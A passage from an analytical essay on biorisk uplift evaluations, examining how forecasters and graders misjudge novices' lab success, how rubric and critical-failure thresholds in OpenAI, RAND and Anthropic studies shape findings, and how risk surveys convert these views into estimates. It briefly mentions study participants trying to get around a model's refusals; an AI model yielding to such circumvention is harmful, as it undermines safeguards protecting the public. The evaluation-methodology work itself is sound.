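The organisers avoided the virologist's possible mistake, because they calculated the combined rate from the separate ones. They also allowed for people who do well at cell culture tending to do well at virus production. If two tasks have success rates p and q, and r is the correlation between succeeding at one and succeeding at the other, the share of people who complete both is:

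pq + r√(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

Rates of 53 and 42 percent with a correlation of 0.40 give a joint rate of 32 percent. Multiplying this by 58.5 percent for cloning gives 18.8 percent.

Two of the three success rates that the organisers put into their formula were far too high. The formula itself gives too low an answer, because it treats cloning as unrelated to the other tasks, when people who succeeded at one task tended to succeed at the others. With the internet group's actual rates, it gives 2.4 percent, but 6.6 percent finished. The error in the formula therefore partly offset the overestimated rates.

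The organisers assumed a success rate for each task, which allows a small test of both calibration and resolution, the ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones. Calibration was poor. The assumed rates for the internet group averaged 51 percent, but the actual average was 28.5 percent. Resolution was also poor, since the assumed rates were all within nine points of 50 percent, while the actual rates ranged from 12 to 55 percent. The organisers expected cloning to be the easiest of the three tasks, but it proved much harder than cell culture.

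The experts also misjudged where AI would help. They assumed it would add 27 points in cloning and only 5 in cell culture, but the AI group finished 3 points behind in cloning and 14 points ahead in cell culture. Three tasks are too few to measure resolution properly, but an organiser who had used these forecasts to choose which task to watch most closely for signs of uplift would have chosen the wrong one.

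### The surprise about cell culture

Hong and colleagues report that novices found cell culture easier than expected, but their planning figures don't fit this well. The organisers assumed that 53 percent of the internet group would succeed, and 55 percent did. The surprise must concern some other expectation, perhaps a general belief among biologists that novices need a teacher to learn sterile technique. That makes it weaker evidence that experts underestimate novices than a forecast that was far too low would be. The AI group is a better example of underestimation, because the organisers assumed 58 percent would succeed and 69 percent did, although chance could just about explain a gap of that size.

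Cell culture was the only core task for which the organisers' baseline estimate was nearly right, and people who stress tacit knowledge would have expected it to go worst. If experts simply rated every task as too easy, the organisers should have been too optimistic about cell culture as well. Subtracting a fixed number of points from all their estimates would have improved those for the other two core tasks but made the cell culture estimate worse.

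### What the optimism cost

With the assumed rates, about 75 people in each group would have given the trial a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference. The organisers could expect about 45 people in total to complete all three tasks, but only nine did.

The assumed effect was roughly a tripling of the odds of success. Starting from the internet group's actual rate, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling and roughly half that chance of detecting a doubling. It was therefore likely to miss a smaller effect that might also have mattered.

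Better forecasts would have led to a different trial. For a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates p and q, with the one-sided test that the organisers planned, the number of people each group needs is approximately:

8.57 × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / (q − p)²

The organisers' rates give a required sample size of about 72. The median forecasts of the whole sample of forecasters (12 and 27 percent) give about 115, and those of the superforecasters (8 and 16 percent) give about 280. If the organisers had surveyed superforecasters before recruiting, they would have learned that they needed either nearly four times as many people or a main outcome that more people would reach.

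### How different the groups were

Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters did best and the virologists worst, but they warn against drawing firm conclusions from a single noisy result. None of the differences they tested between groups was statistically significant. The closest to significance was on the AI forecast, where the virologists' median was 40 percent and everyone else's was 20 percent. If the groups didn't really differ, a gap that large would arise by chance about 6.5 percent of the time. For the forecast without AI, where the medians were 30 and 10 percent, that probability is about 18 percent.

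The superforecasters' lead over the two expert groups combined looks weaker still. Without AI, the superforecasters' median was 8 percent and the experts' was 20 percent, but the test gives a figure of about 73 percent. This kind of test compares averages, which must have been much closer than the medians, relative to the spread of answers. A few superforecasters with very high answers could have caused this. The typical superforecaster was accurate, but an organiser who picks one at random may get someone less accurate.

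The ranking of the three groups also held up only moderately well in a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing answers to see how much a result depends on who happened to take part. The order stayed the same in more than 75 percent of the draws. Parry and colleagues call this robust, which overstates the result if the order changed in close to a quarter of them.

Their list of the most accurate forecasters is more persuasive. They scored everyone on 12 questions with known answers, and the top 15 were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the top 15 of the 77 forecasters would include no virologists only about 1.5 percent of the time. Parry and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoff of 15 is arbitrary, and the scoring rewards people for stating well-judged ranges, which superforecasters practise. Still,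 bad luck alone is unlikely to explain the virologists' absence from the list.

It is less clear that the superforecasters understood novices better. The success rates were low, so anyone who habitually gave low forecasts would have scored well. The same habit would have given the superforecasters poor scores in a trial where most novices succeeded, such as the small one at Los Alamos. They may well deserve credit for knowing that most attempts at difficult things fail, but that general knowledge wouldn't help anyone judge whether cell culture or cloning is harder for novices.

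### Why the forecasts were too high

The virologists' error about novices is what the curse of knowledge would produce, but several other explanations fit as well.

The experts may have forecast too high because they imagined an easier trial, with the kind of help their own students get. A forecast of 30 percent might have been reasonable for a trial like the one at Los Alamos, where three of the five volunteers without AI completed a shorter task with staff on hand to help. But unfamiliarity with the conditions can't explain why the organisers of the larger trial also guessed too high. They had written its rules themselves and still assumed that 58.5 percent of people without AI would succeed at cloning.

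Another possible explanation is that forecasters favour the middle of the scale, as Tullis and Feder suspected their students did, which makes forecasts too high when the true rate is close to zero. This could explain why the organisers were right about cell culture, where the true rate was near 50 percent, and wrong about the other two tasks. Superforecasters should be less prone to this bias because they have a lot of practice with questions whose answers are close to zero. A trial with a success rate of 90 percent would distinguish this explanation from the curse of knowledge, because favouring the middle would make the forecasts too low.

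A simpler explanation for the error about AI is that people usually expect treatments to work better than they do. The best evidence comes from DellaVigna and Vivalt's *Forecasting Social Science* (2025), which analysed 53,298 forecasts of the results of 100 research projects posted on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers invite others to predict their findings. For the 66 projects that had results, forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but their average forecast still predicted fairly well which effects would be larger. Academics did slightly better than other people, but expertise in the particular field didn't improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

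The forecasts of AI's effect fit this pattern closely. Every group overestimated it, and the virologists did about as well as the superforecasters. Hong and colleagues cite the same research to explain why fewer people completed the tasks than they had anticipated, but it can't explain all of that, because the success rate of novices without AI is not a treatment effect. A general tendency to overestimate treatments would lead a virologist to expect too much of the chatbot, but it wouldn't lead her to expect 30 percent of novices to succeed without one.

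*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) compared 640 behavioural scientists' predictions of study results with the actual results.

| Treatment | Average predicted effect | Average actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement to go to the gym | 2.5 extra visits a week | 1 extra visit every six weeks |
| Text messages about flu vaccination | 4.5 more vaccinations per 100 people | 2.1 more per 100 |
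| Nudges tested by two US organisations | 5.0 percentage points | 1.6 percentage points |

In all three cases, a prediction of no effect would have been more accurate than the scientists' forecasts. The same is true of the laboratory trial, where a forecast of "no difference" would have missed AI's observed effect by 1.4 points, a smaller error than that of any group's median forecast. Always predicting no effect would still be unreliable, because some treatments work.

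Experience helped a little, if at all. In the study of nudges, scientists who had run more than five such trials overestimated the effects by 1.4 points less than those who had run none, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the most experienced group still overestimated by 2.2 points. Bowen suggests that people concentrate on the treatment and forget the other things that affect the outcome. For example, a forecaster may consider the encouraging message a gym member reads but not her job or her health. Similarly, a forecaster who pictures a novice asking a chatbot a question can forget the eight weeks of bench work and the deadline.

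Forecasters also had specific reasons to expect a lot from AI. Models were already beating virologists on written tests, and Zhang and colleagues later found that AI helped novices substantially on computer-based biology tasks. General enthusiasm about AI is a less likely reason for overestimating how much it would help beginners, because forecasters have also underestimated what AI systems know. In the survey reported in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but when the researchers checked, models had already done it.

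If the error about AI is mostly the general error in forecasting treatment effects, forecasters can correct for it without knowing anything about laboratories. DellaVigna and Vivalt show how to shrink such forecasts towards more realistic values and use the result to choose a trial's size. Forecasts by AI systems may need less correction, since Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, found their forecasts of economics trials fairly well calibrated. Neither finding helps with the virologists' larger error about novices, because there is no comparable collection of scored forecasts of how often beginners succeed at tasks.

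### What forecasters expect from a repeat

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the result and saw each other's predictions. Parry and colleagues then asked them to predict the result of repeating the trial with newer models. The median forecast for the AI group was 7 percent in 2026, rising to 11 percent in 2030.

Half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6 and 7.5 percent. One participant in a trial of this size accounts for 1.3 percentage points, so these forecasts differed by about one participant at most. Each forecaster may have been much less certain than that. But as a group they had moved from 27 percent almost all the way to the trial's result, which was based on four successes and has a 95 percent interval that reaches 13 percent.

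The experts may have overcorrected. They learned from the trial that few novices complete these tasks and that the AI models of mid-2025 didn't noticeably help. The first finding should still be roughly true in a repeat, but the second could change with each new model. In 2025, only 16 percent of the AI group succeeded at cloning, which limited the group's combined rate. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models give better advice on cloning, and that improvement alone could raise the combined rate well above 7 percent.

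## Expert grading of plans and AI answers

Graders judge only whether a written plan would work, whereas forecasters predict how many novices will succeed at a task. Because nobody has to carry out the plan, researchers can use grading to study dangerous work and can repeat the study for each important new AI model.

In a graded uplift study, one group of people writes a plan using only the internet, and another group uses the internet and an AI model. Experts score the plans with a rubric, ideally without knowing who used AI, and the researchers compare the groups' average scores. They then use a threshold to infer from these scores what people could do. For example, a company might decide in advance to treat a model as a possible danger if people who use it score twice as high as people who don't.

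### Where a view of novices enters

An expert who writes a rubric from memory will probably leave out some steps, just as surgeons leave out many when they teach. She also has to decide how many points each step is worth, and the mistakes that matter most in her own work may not be the ones that stop a beginner.

The grader then has to decide how to treat missing details. If a recipe says to fry onions "until done", a chef knows what that looks like and may give it full marks, but a beginner could burn the onions. Finally, someone has to set the score at which a plan is good enough for a novice to succeed with it, which requires an idea of what novices can manage.

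Replacing a punctured bicycle tube shows how these choices work. Suppose the job has ten steps, and a mechanic's rubric lists six of them: take the wheel off, lever off the tyre, swap the tube, push the tyre back on, pump it up and refit the wheel. She does the other four without thinking: feeling inside the tyre for the thorn, putting a little air in the new tube before fitting it, checking that the tube isn't trapped under the tyre's edge, and making sure the wheel sits straight before she tightens it.

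Carla's plan covers the mechanic's six steps and Dev's covers all ten, so both score six out of six. Suppose a beginner has a 90 percent chance of getting a step right if the plan mentions it and a 50 percent chance if it doesn't, and any mistake spoils the repair. The beginner's chance of success is then 0.9^10, or 35 percent, with Dev's plan and 0.9^6 × 0.5^4, or about 3 percent, with Carla's. The mechanic may not notice the difference, because she could fix the tyre with either plan.

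This matters less if researchers only want to compare two groups, since the same rubric inflates both groups' scores. The invented figures below show three different ways AI could help. People with only the internet cover 60 percent of the listed steps and 20 percent of the unlisted ones.

| | Listed steps covered = rubric score (%) | Unlisted steps covered (%) | All ten steps covered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
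| Internet only | 60 | 20 | 44 |
| AI adds both kinds equally | 80 | 40 | 64 |
| AI adds only listed steps | 80 | 20 | 56 |
| AI adds only unlisted steps | 60 | 70 | 64 |

If AI adds listed and unlisted steps equally, the rubric score is 16 points too high for each group, so the bias cancels out and the 20-point difference is correct. If AI adds only listed steps, the rubric shows a gain of 20 points when the real gain is 12. If AI adds only unlisted steps, the rubric shows no gain, although the plans have improved by 20 points.

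Even in the first case, the bias distorts the ratio (1.33 for the rubric scores, 1.45 for the steps actually covered). It also affects any threshold applied to the AI group alone, so plans that cover 64 percent of the steps would pass a 75 percent threshold.

A rubric can also be too strict. Suppose a second mechanic's rubric lists all ten steps and five details, such as taking the cap off the valve and using a pump that fits. Dev's plan scores 10 out of 15 because he left the details out, but a beginner hardly needs them. If the pump doesn't fit, the beginner finds out at once and gets another, whereas she won't find the thorn until the new tube goes flat. If the mechanic counts a missing detail as fatal, she will reject a plan that works, and the researchers will underestimate what novices could do with it. And if AI-written plans routinely include such details, the AI group will score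 higher even though its plans lead to no more repaired tyres.

### The first graded studies

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone completed five written research tasks, each taking about 20 to 30 minutes.

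Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and the rubrics. One of its experts, who had a doctorate in virology, graded the answers without knowing who had used AI. A second expert confirmed the grades, and OpenAI checked them again with an automatic grader. OpenAI does not report how often the graders agreed. The second expert seems to have reviewed the existing grades instead of grading the answers from scratch, which would make independent agreement impossible to measure.

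Graders used rubrics to compare each answer with a model answer, and OpenAI doesn't mention telling them how skilled a user to imagine. They gave one score out of ten for accuracy, meaning whether the answer included the key steps, and another for completeness, meaning whether it included the tacit information needed to carry them out. Scoring completeness was a sensible attempt to catch steps like feeling for the thorn. But the rubric's author still had to think of those steps, so the score could only catch the ones an expert remembers when she tries.

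If someone missed an early step, OpenAI gave them no points for later steps in the same category, because the mistake would have prevented further progress. This treats serious errors more realistically than a simple count of points would, but it doesn't account for steps missing from the grading list.

| | Gain in accuracy with AI (points out of 10) | Gain in completeness with AI (points out of 10) |
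|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Students | 0.25 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. Experts appear to have benefited more than students, but their version of GPT-4 answered dangerous questions directly, while students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

OpenAI itself raises another possible explanation for the gain in completeness. AI models write long, detailed answers, whereas people who search the internet don't always write down everything relevant that they find. Carla may know to look for the thorn but leave that step out of her plan. The omission would lower her marks, but it wouldn't affect the repair if she fixed the tyre herself.

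OpenAI used an accuracy score of 8 out of 10 as its threshold for concern, although in principle only a 10 meant success. It acknowledged that it didn't know how much extra access to information would be dangerous. The study doesn't link a score of 8 to any particular chance that a student, or anyone else, would succeed.

For the RAND report *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) gave twelve teams of three researchers seven weeks to plan a hypothetical attack, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two AI models. Four experts in biology and four in security scored each plan's feasibility from 1 to 9. They knew what resources the scenario gave the attackers and took these into account, but they apparently knew nothing specific about anyone's laboratory skills.

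Plans written with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average. A difference at least that large would arise by chance nearly two times in three if AI had no effect. The study was only big enough to detect a change of about one point.

The graders submitted scores before a two-day meeting. For each plan, the grader who had given the lowest score explained why, followed by the one who had given the highest and then the others. Everyone then scored the plan again. Mouton and colleagues report that the graders agreed about most plans from the start, and suggest that future studies could discuss only the large disagreements. But scores fell by an average of more than half a point after the meeting, over twice the difference between the groups.

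If graders who already agree all lower their scores after hearing one another's objections, they probably hadn't all noticed the same flaws. Each may have mentally filled gaps in the plan or answer that a colleague spotted. The scores could also have dropped because the harshest grader always spoke first. Either way, agreement between experts is weak evidence that they are right about novices, since experts with the same training are likely to fill the same gaps. Mouton and colleagues also point out that identical scores can have very different reasons.

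Their treatment of fatal flaws was fairly lenient. They combined the two kinds of feasibility with a geometric mean:

overall score = √(biology score × security score)

The geometric mean lowers the score of an uneven plan more than an ordinary average does. One team with AI scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for security, which gives 2.37 instead of 2.88. But a score of 1 means the plan is unworkable, and a plan with a 1 for biology and a 9 for security would still get a 3 overall.

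RAND also tried three teams with other backgrounds. Two had little experience of either biology or AI, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15, even though they could use AI. The third team, AI specialists without a biology background, came first with a score of 5.24, but only four experts scored its plan, and they didn't hold the discussion that lowered the other scores. A typical reduction would have put it behind the second-placed plan, which scored 5.11.

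### Critical failures in Anthropic's trials

In Anthropic's earlier trials, people had up to two days to draft a plan with or without Claude. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one trial with groups of eight to ten people and names the consultancy Deloitte as the grader. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes the graders as biodefense experts who used a detailed rubric.

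Later trials tested people with more training. Anthropic asked PhD-level experts to write a protocol for a difficult virology task, according to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the report on the model's abilities and risks that it published at release). Deloitte designed the trial and the rubric. The card doesn't say who the graders were, how closely they agreed or what they assumed about the person who would follow the protocol.

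The rubric included 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would probably ruin the work. Anthropic decided in advance that it would take the result as an important sign of growing capability if the AI group scored more than twice as high as the internet group or averaged fewer than 4.5 critical failures.

The AI group averaged 5.8 critical failures and scored 1.97 times as high as the other group, narrowly missing the first threshold. It averaged 66.8 percent of the available points and needed about 67.8 percent. If the rubric had 96 points, as it did in a later trial, one more point per plan would have been enough. A grader who filled one more gap in each of the AI group's plans, but not in the other group's, could therefore have changed the finding.

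Counting critical failures avoids some of the problems with adding up points, because good marks elsewhere can't offset a fatal mistake. But an omission is only fatal if the reader doesn't correct it, so Carla's plan has four critical failures for a beginner and none for a mechanic. The count is probably too low if experts forget steps, since they can't list a failure they haven't thought of, and too high if novices would notice and correct some of the mistakes.

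In 2026, Anthropic reported a similar trial for Claude Mythos Preview, with biologists who had doctorates but no background in weapons or defence. Their plans averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the best had two. This result would have met the threshold of 4.5 from the Opus 4.5 trial, but Anthropic had since lowered the threshold to 1.8, explaining that the task involved a known, published protocol. The result therefore did not count as notable.

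That comparison is an inference from the two cards. The practical effect was probably small, because Anthropic already had safeguards against people with basic technical training misusing the model, but the comparison shows that the choice of threshold matters a lot. If every critical failure were equally likely and independent of the others, a plan's chance of having none would be (1 − average/18)^18.

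| Average critical failures (of 18) | Plans with none (%) |
|---|---|
| 5.8 (with Opus 4.5) | 0.1 |
| 4.5 (earlier threshold) | 0.6 |
| 4.3 (with Mythos Preview) | 0.7 |
| 1.8 (later threshold) | 15 |

Mistakes usually cluster in the weaker plans, so the real shares would be higher. Still, the earlier threshold would have triggered a warning when almost no plans were free of fatal mistakes, while the later one triggers a warning only when a fair number are. Either could be reasonable, depending on how early a company wants a warning. Neither measures what share of novices would succeed, and Anthropic itself says that a large gap remains between having a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

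### Experts who rate the AI's help

Anthropic also asks experts to work with a model and rate its help. For Mythos Preview, more than a dozen specialists rated uplift from 0 to 4 and the feasibility of the resulting plans from 0 to 3. The median uplift rating was 2, which meant roughly that the model saved an expert meaningful time.

Anthropic treats a median rating of 2 or more as a meaningful sign that a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. However, the rating describes help to an expert. A beginner may gain less because she can't recognise the model's mistakes, or much more because she needs advice that an expert would find obvious. The feasibility scale has a similar problem, since its highest level describes a plan that a motivated expert could carry out.

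Several specialists thought the model helped most where the user knew least. One cautioned that this impression might arise partly because people struggle to spot errors outside their own field. Graders could have the same problem. For example, a virologist may grade a plan's logistics too generously because they miss its errors.

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 hadn't crossed its higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In Anthropic's system card of September 2026, chemistry experts disagreed sharply about Claude Mythos 5.1. Two rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. The biology experts' median was again 2. Anthropic publishes the individual ratings, which are more informative than an average, but three chemists are too few to tell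 whether the third was unusually strict or the other two unusually generous.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably hasn't crossed the higher threshold, but criticises Anthropic for relying so heavily on subjective judgments from possibly fewer than ten experts and for not having outsiders verify the finding.

For the same model, Anthropic also reports an exercise on protecting crops from disease. Five biologists with doctorates, two plant pathologists and three general microbiologists, each worked with an expert in using AI. The plant pathologists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but independent graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best microbiologist's team beat one of the plant pathologists' teams on every measure.

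Anthropic and the organisers conclude that AI let the generalists largely overcome their lack of expertise. That may be right, but the written plans may also have hidden the difference between generalists and specialists. The specialists noticed that parts of a design conflicted, which the model hadn't pointed out, and carrying out the work might require many more observations like that. Nobody tried the plans on real crops, and the generalists were trained biologists, so the exercise provides little evidence about novices.

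The Mythos 5.1 card's most relevant evidence about novices is that users who knew how to challenge the model's advice tended to catch its errors, while those who didn't carried the errors into their plans. Anthropic's science fellows, who took part as non-experts, produced plans that graders considered only marginally feasible. An expert writing a plan removes errors that a novice would keep, so studies of experts probably overstate how good a novice's plan would be.

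### The Virology Capabilities Test

Researchers can also grade an AI model's answers. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test covers practical virology problems, often with an image. In the version that Anthropic uses, each question has several statements, and the model must select all the correct ones and no others. Virologists average 22.1 percent.

That low score is partly due to the marking, which counts a question as correct only if every statement in it is judged correctly. If a question had five statements, someone who judged 74 percent of statements correctly would get only about 22 percent of questions right (0.74^5 ≈ 0.22). A model that scores 58 percent would be judging about 90 percent of statements correctly. The model still does better than the expert, but the gap is smaller for single statements than for whole questions.

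Anthropic considers a model's performance notable if it matches the virologists' average, and lists the test among those relevant to people with basic technical backgrounds. Opus 4.5 scored 48 percent, Mythos Preview 57 percent and Mythos 5.1 58 percent. All three are far above the virologists' average, so exceeding it no longer indicates whether a newer model would help beginners more. Small differences in score are also little evidence of this, because the ranking can change with the version of the test. Mythos 5 beats Opus 5 by 59 to 55 percent on Anthropic's updated version, but Opus 5 led by 59 to 56 percent on the old one.

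The experts who wrote the questions chose problems that they found difficult, but a beginner may be stuck on something so basic that no virologist would think to ask about it. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, some participants never requested materials for molecular cloning, and no answer to a troubleshooting question would have helped them.

Zhang and colleagues found large gains on virology troubleshooting, which is good evidence that novices can use AI to answer a question someone else has written clearly. In a laboratory, however, a beginner has to describe the problem herself. The test is therefore best treated as a measure of what a model knows about virology. It may overstate how much the model helps novices who can't describe their problem, and it may miss help with the simpler problems that take up most of a beginner's day.

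Some researchers want to replace human graders with software. RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* describes an automatic grader for laboratory protocols written by AI. RAND developed the grader because expert grading is often slow and expensive. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, prefer tests that a program scores against fixed criteria. This removes differences between graders, but people still choose the criteria. Anthropic warns that automatic scoring on one of its design tests may reject some valid approaches and pass others that wouldn't work.

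### Scores and what novices then achieve

No published study appears to have had novices carry out plans graded by experts and then compared the grades with the results. The OpenAI, RAND and Anthropic studies assessed only written answers or plans. Having novices carry out dangerous plans would be irresponsible, but the same comparison could be made with a harmless procedure.

The review of molecular cloning by Rodriguez and colleagues comes closest to testing whether grades of plans predict success. They sorted participants' plans into workable and unworkable ones, which amounts to a grade with two levels. Fewer than half of the people with a workable plan succeeded, so for that task a passing grade didn't mean that a novice would probably succeed. But they sorted the plans after the trial, and every successful participant must have had a workable plan. Their work therefore doesn't show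 whether experts who see only the plans could predict who will succeed.

Liu and colleagues compared simulated scores with laboratory results for an AI model that wrote programs for a liquid-handling robot. The programs worked in all three laboratory attempts, a better record than in the simulated test. Liu and colleagues think this was because a person in the laboratory returned each error message to the model until the program ran, whereas in the simulation the model didn't always check its own work. The simulated score therefore underestimated how well the model would do when mistakes were found quickly. A novice following a written plan may not discover a mistake for weeks, so her results could be worse than the plan's score suggests.

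## Surveys that turn views about novices into risk estimates

The simplest way to get from a success rate to a risk figure is a multiplication:

expected successes = number of attempts × success rate

Suppose 1,000 people try to teach themselves to knit a jumper, and AI multiplies their success rate by 1.33, the ratio implied by the virologists' median forecasts for the trial. The table compares the trial's actual baseline with the one the virologists forecast.

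| Success rate without AI (%) | Jumpers without AI | Jumpers with AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 | 66 | 88 | 22 |
| 30 | 300 | 400 | 100 |

Two people can agree exactly on how much AI helps and still disagree more than fourfold about how many extra jumpers it produces, because any error in the baseline carries over in full to the estimate.

That holds if the expert thinks of AI's effect as a ratio. If she thinks AI adds 10 percentage points, it adds 100 jumpers whatever the baseline is. AI then looks less important to someone who overrates novices, because 100 more jumpers is a smaller proportional gain. Overrating novices can therefore make AI seem more or less dangerous, depending on whether the expert thinks of uplift as a ratio or as added percentage points.

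### When novices are only part of the risk

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), published by the AI policy institute GovAI, estimates the annual chance that someone acting alone causes an epidemic. For each of three groups (biologists with doctorates, science and engineering graduates, and everyone else), the model multiplies the number of people by the share who could do the laboratory work, the share of those who could overcome the other practical obstacles, the share who would try, and the chance that an attempt leads to an epidemic.

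Righetti puts the risk at 0.15 percent a year without further help from AI. In one scenario, AI raises the graduates' success rate in the laboratory from 1 to 11 percent, and there are some other changes. The number of people able to carry out an attack then grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk grows only sevenfold, to 1.05 percent a year.

The risk grows more slowly because Righetti assumes that biologists with doctorates, though few, are much more likely to try and already fairly likely to succeed. Multiplying Righetti's central estimates shows that these biologists account for about three quarters of the baseline risk. Their success rate starts at 20 percent, so AI can't increase it elevenfold.

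Much of the sevenfold increase also comes from assumptions unrelated to how hard the work is for a novice. For example, Righetti assumes that twice as many graduates would try if they knew AI could help them. With the same central estimates, raising only the graduates' success rate from 1 to 11 percent roughly triples the risk.

A short formula captures this dilution. If novices account for a share s of the risk, and their success rate is multiplied by k, then:

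new risk ÷ old risk = 1 + s × (k − 1)

An expert who overestimates novices' success rate by a factor of 4.5 overestimates the risk by the same factor if novices account for all of it. If novices account for a quarter of the risk, as in Righetti's baseline, the same mistake makes the risk estimate slightly less than double what it should be.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median risk estimate rose from 0.1 to 0.6 percent in the same scenario, close to Righetti's figures. Because they had read Righetti's draft first, their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be. Some found it hard to treat the factors separately, since people who succeed at one stage are more likely to succeed at the next. Righetti raised the later success rates to allow for this, but one reviewer called the two stages "too intertwined"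 to estimate that way.

### Questions that assume a success rate

In a 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. It also asked how that risk would change under various assumptions about AI. About three quarters of the experts had expertise in wet-lab biology.

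| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of annual risk (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to complete a demanding virology task | 1.25 |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and mandatory screening by DNA suppliers | 0.4 |

In the third question, the expert assumes a given novice success rate. An expert who misjudges novices can therefore still answer it sensibly, and researchers can later combine her answer with a measured success rate. But her answer doesn't show what she thinks novices can do now, which makes it hard to interpret.

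Suppose four respondents all say the risk would rise from 0.3 to 1.25 percent but hold different views of novices. The formula gives the share of today's risk that each must attribute to novices if nothing else changes.

| Novices who could do the task now, in her view (%) | Increase if half could do it | Share of today's risk that comes from novices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50-fold | 6 |
| 5 | 10-fold | 35 |
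| 10 | 5-fold | 79 |
| 25 | 2-fold | Over 100 |

The results would show the same number for all four respondents, even though their views about novices differ. The first thinks novices account for little of the risk today, while the third thinks they account for most of it. The fourth's answers are consistent only if she also expects something else to change, such as more people trying or AI helping with the other steps.

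The survey asked separately about novices, although its headline findings leave this out. According to Righetti, the median respondent thought 0.8 percent of science graduates would succeed at a task of this kind after three months of effort, 3.5 percent after six months and 7 percent after a year. Righetti calculates an overall rate of about 1 percent after allowing for how few people would persist that long. A typical respondent would therefore be close to the first row, but individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so the panel probably included people from every row.

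These estimates are far below the 12 percent that the median forecaster later predicted for novices without AI in the trial by Hong and colleagues. The 2025 panel was judging a harder task, which no published trial has tested, so its lower estimates aren't evidence that it understood novices better.

The median expert also thought the risk would be slightly higher if AI passed a written test (1.5 percent) than if half of non-experts could do the laboratory work (1.25 percent), even though the second is much more direct evidence about novices. Respondents may have taken the test as a sign that AI would help trained biologists too, or their estimates may have been too rough for the difference to mean anything. Either way, their risk estimates didn't closely follow novice ability.

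### The test that AI passed early

OpenAI's o3 had matched the virologists on that test by April 2025, years earlier than most respondents expected. Underestimating AI in this way would make a risk estimate too low. An expert who also overestimates novices can therefore arrive at a reasonable figure only because the two errors offset each other.

By their own answers, the experts should have raised their estimate from 0.3 percent to about 1.5 percent after learning that AI had already passed. The later survey by Parry and colleagues is the closest thing to a check on this. It began after the institute had published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, its full report on the first survey. The median forecaster again put the risk for 2028 at 0.3 percent, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars in damage.

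The two panels weren't the same, and the second may have decided that the test was a poor guide to danger. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about any statement that experts would raise their estimates fivefold if AI reached some threshold, because people may not draw the conclusions they predicted once they see the actual finding.

### How forecasters revised their estimates

The later survey is a better test because the same people answered before and after learning the trial's result. Of the 65 who returned, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

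The median estimate fell by a third, but the typical respondent didn't lower theirs, as the median of the 65 individual changes was zero. The median estimate also depends on who is counted. Parry and colleagues explain in a footnote that one of their charts shows 0.2 percent for the first survey because it includes all 77 original forecasters, yet their main text gives 0.3 percent for the full sample too. The drop from 0.3 to 0.2 is therefore about as large as the uncertainty over the starting figure.

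The counts are firmer evidence that estimates fell, since 26 people lowered theirs and nine raised them. If those 35 people had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur only about six times in 1,000.

Forecasters also estimated the risk under hypothetical results of a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models.

| Assumed success rate with AI (%) | Median estimate of annual risk (%) |
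|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 |
| 25 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 1.3 |

These points lie almost on a straight line, with each extra percentage point of novice success adding about 0.02 percentage points of risk. Extending the line to zero novice success gives a risk of 0.2 percent. Taken literally, this means about two thirds of the risk at a 5 percent success rate would remain even if no novice ever succeeded.

The last figure is very close to the 1.25 percent that the 2025 experts gave for a scenario in which half of non-experts could complete a virology task. But the 2025 question concerned a complete project, whereas the trial tested three of the skills that such a project requires, so half of novices succeeding at the project should be more alarming. The similar answers suggest that respondents may have reacted more to the word "half" than to what the novices could do.

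The panel's risk estimate was also inconsistent with its forecast of novices. Before the result, the median forecaster expected 27 percent of novices with AI to succeed, which corresponds on the line to a risk of a little over 0.7 percent. But the median risk estimate was 0.3 percent, which corresponds to a success rate of 5 percent. Medians of different questions can come from different people, so perhaps no individual was inconsistent, but the panel as a whole does not seem to have based its risk estimate on its forecast.

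### Why the estimates moved so little

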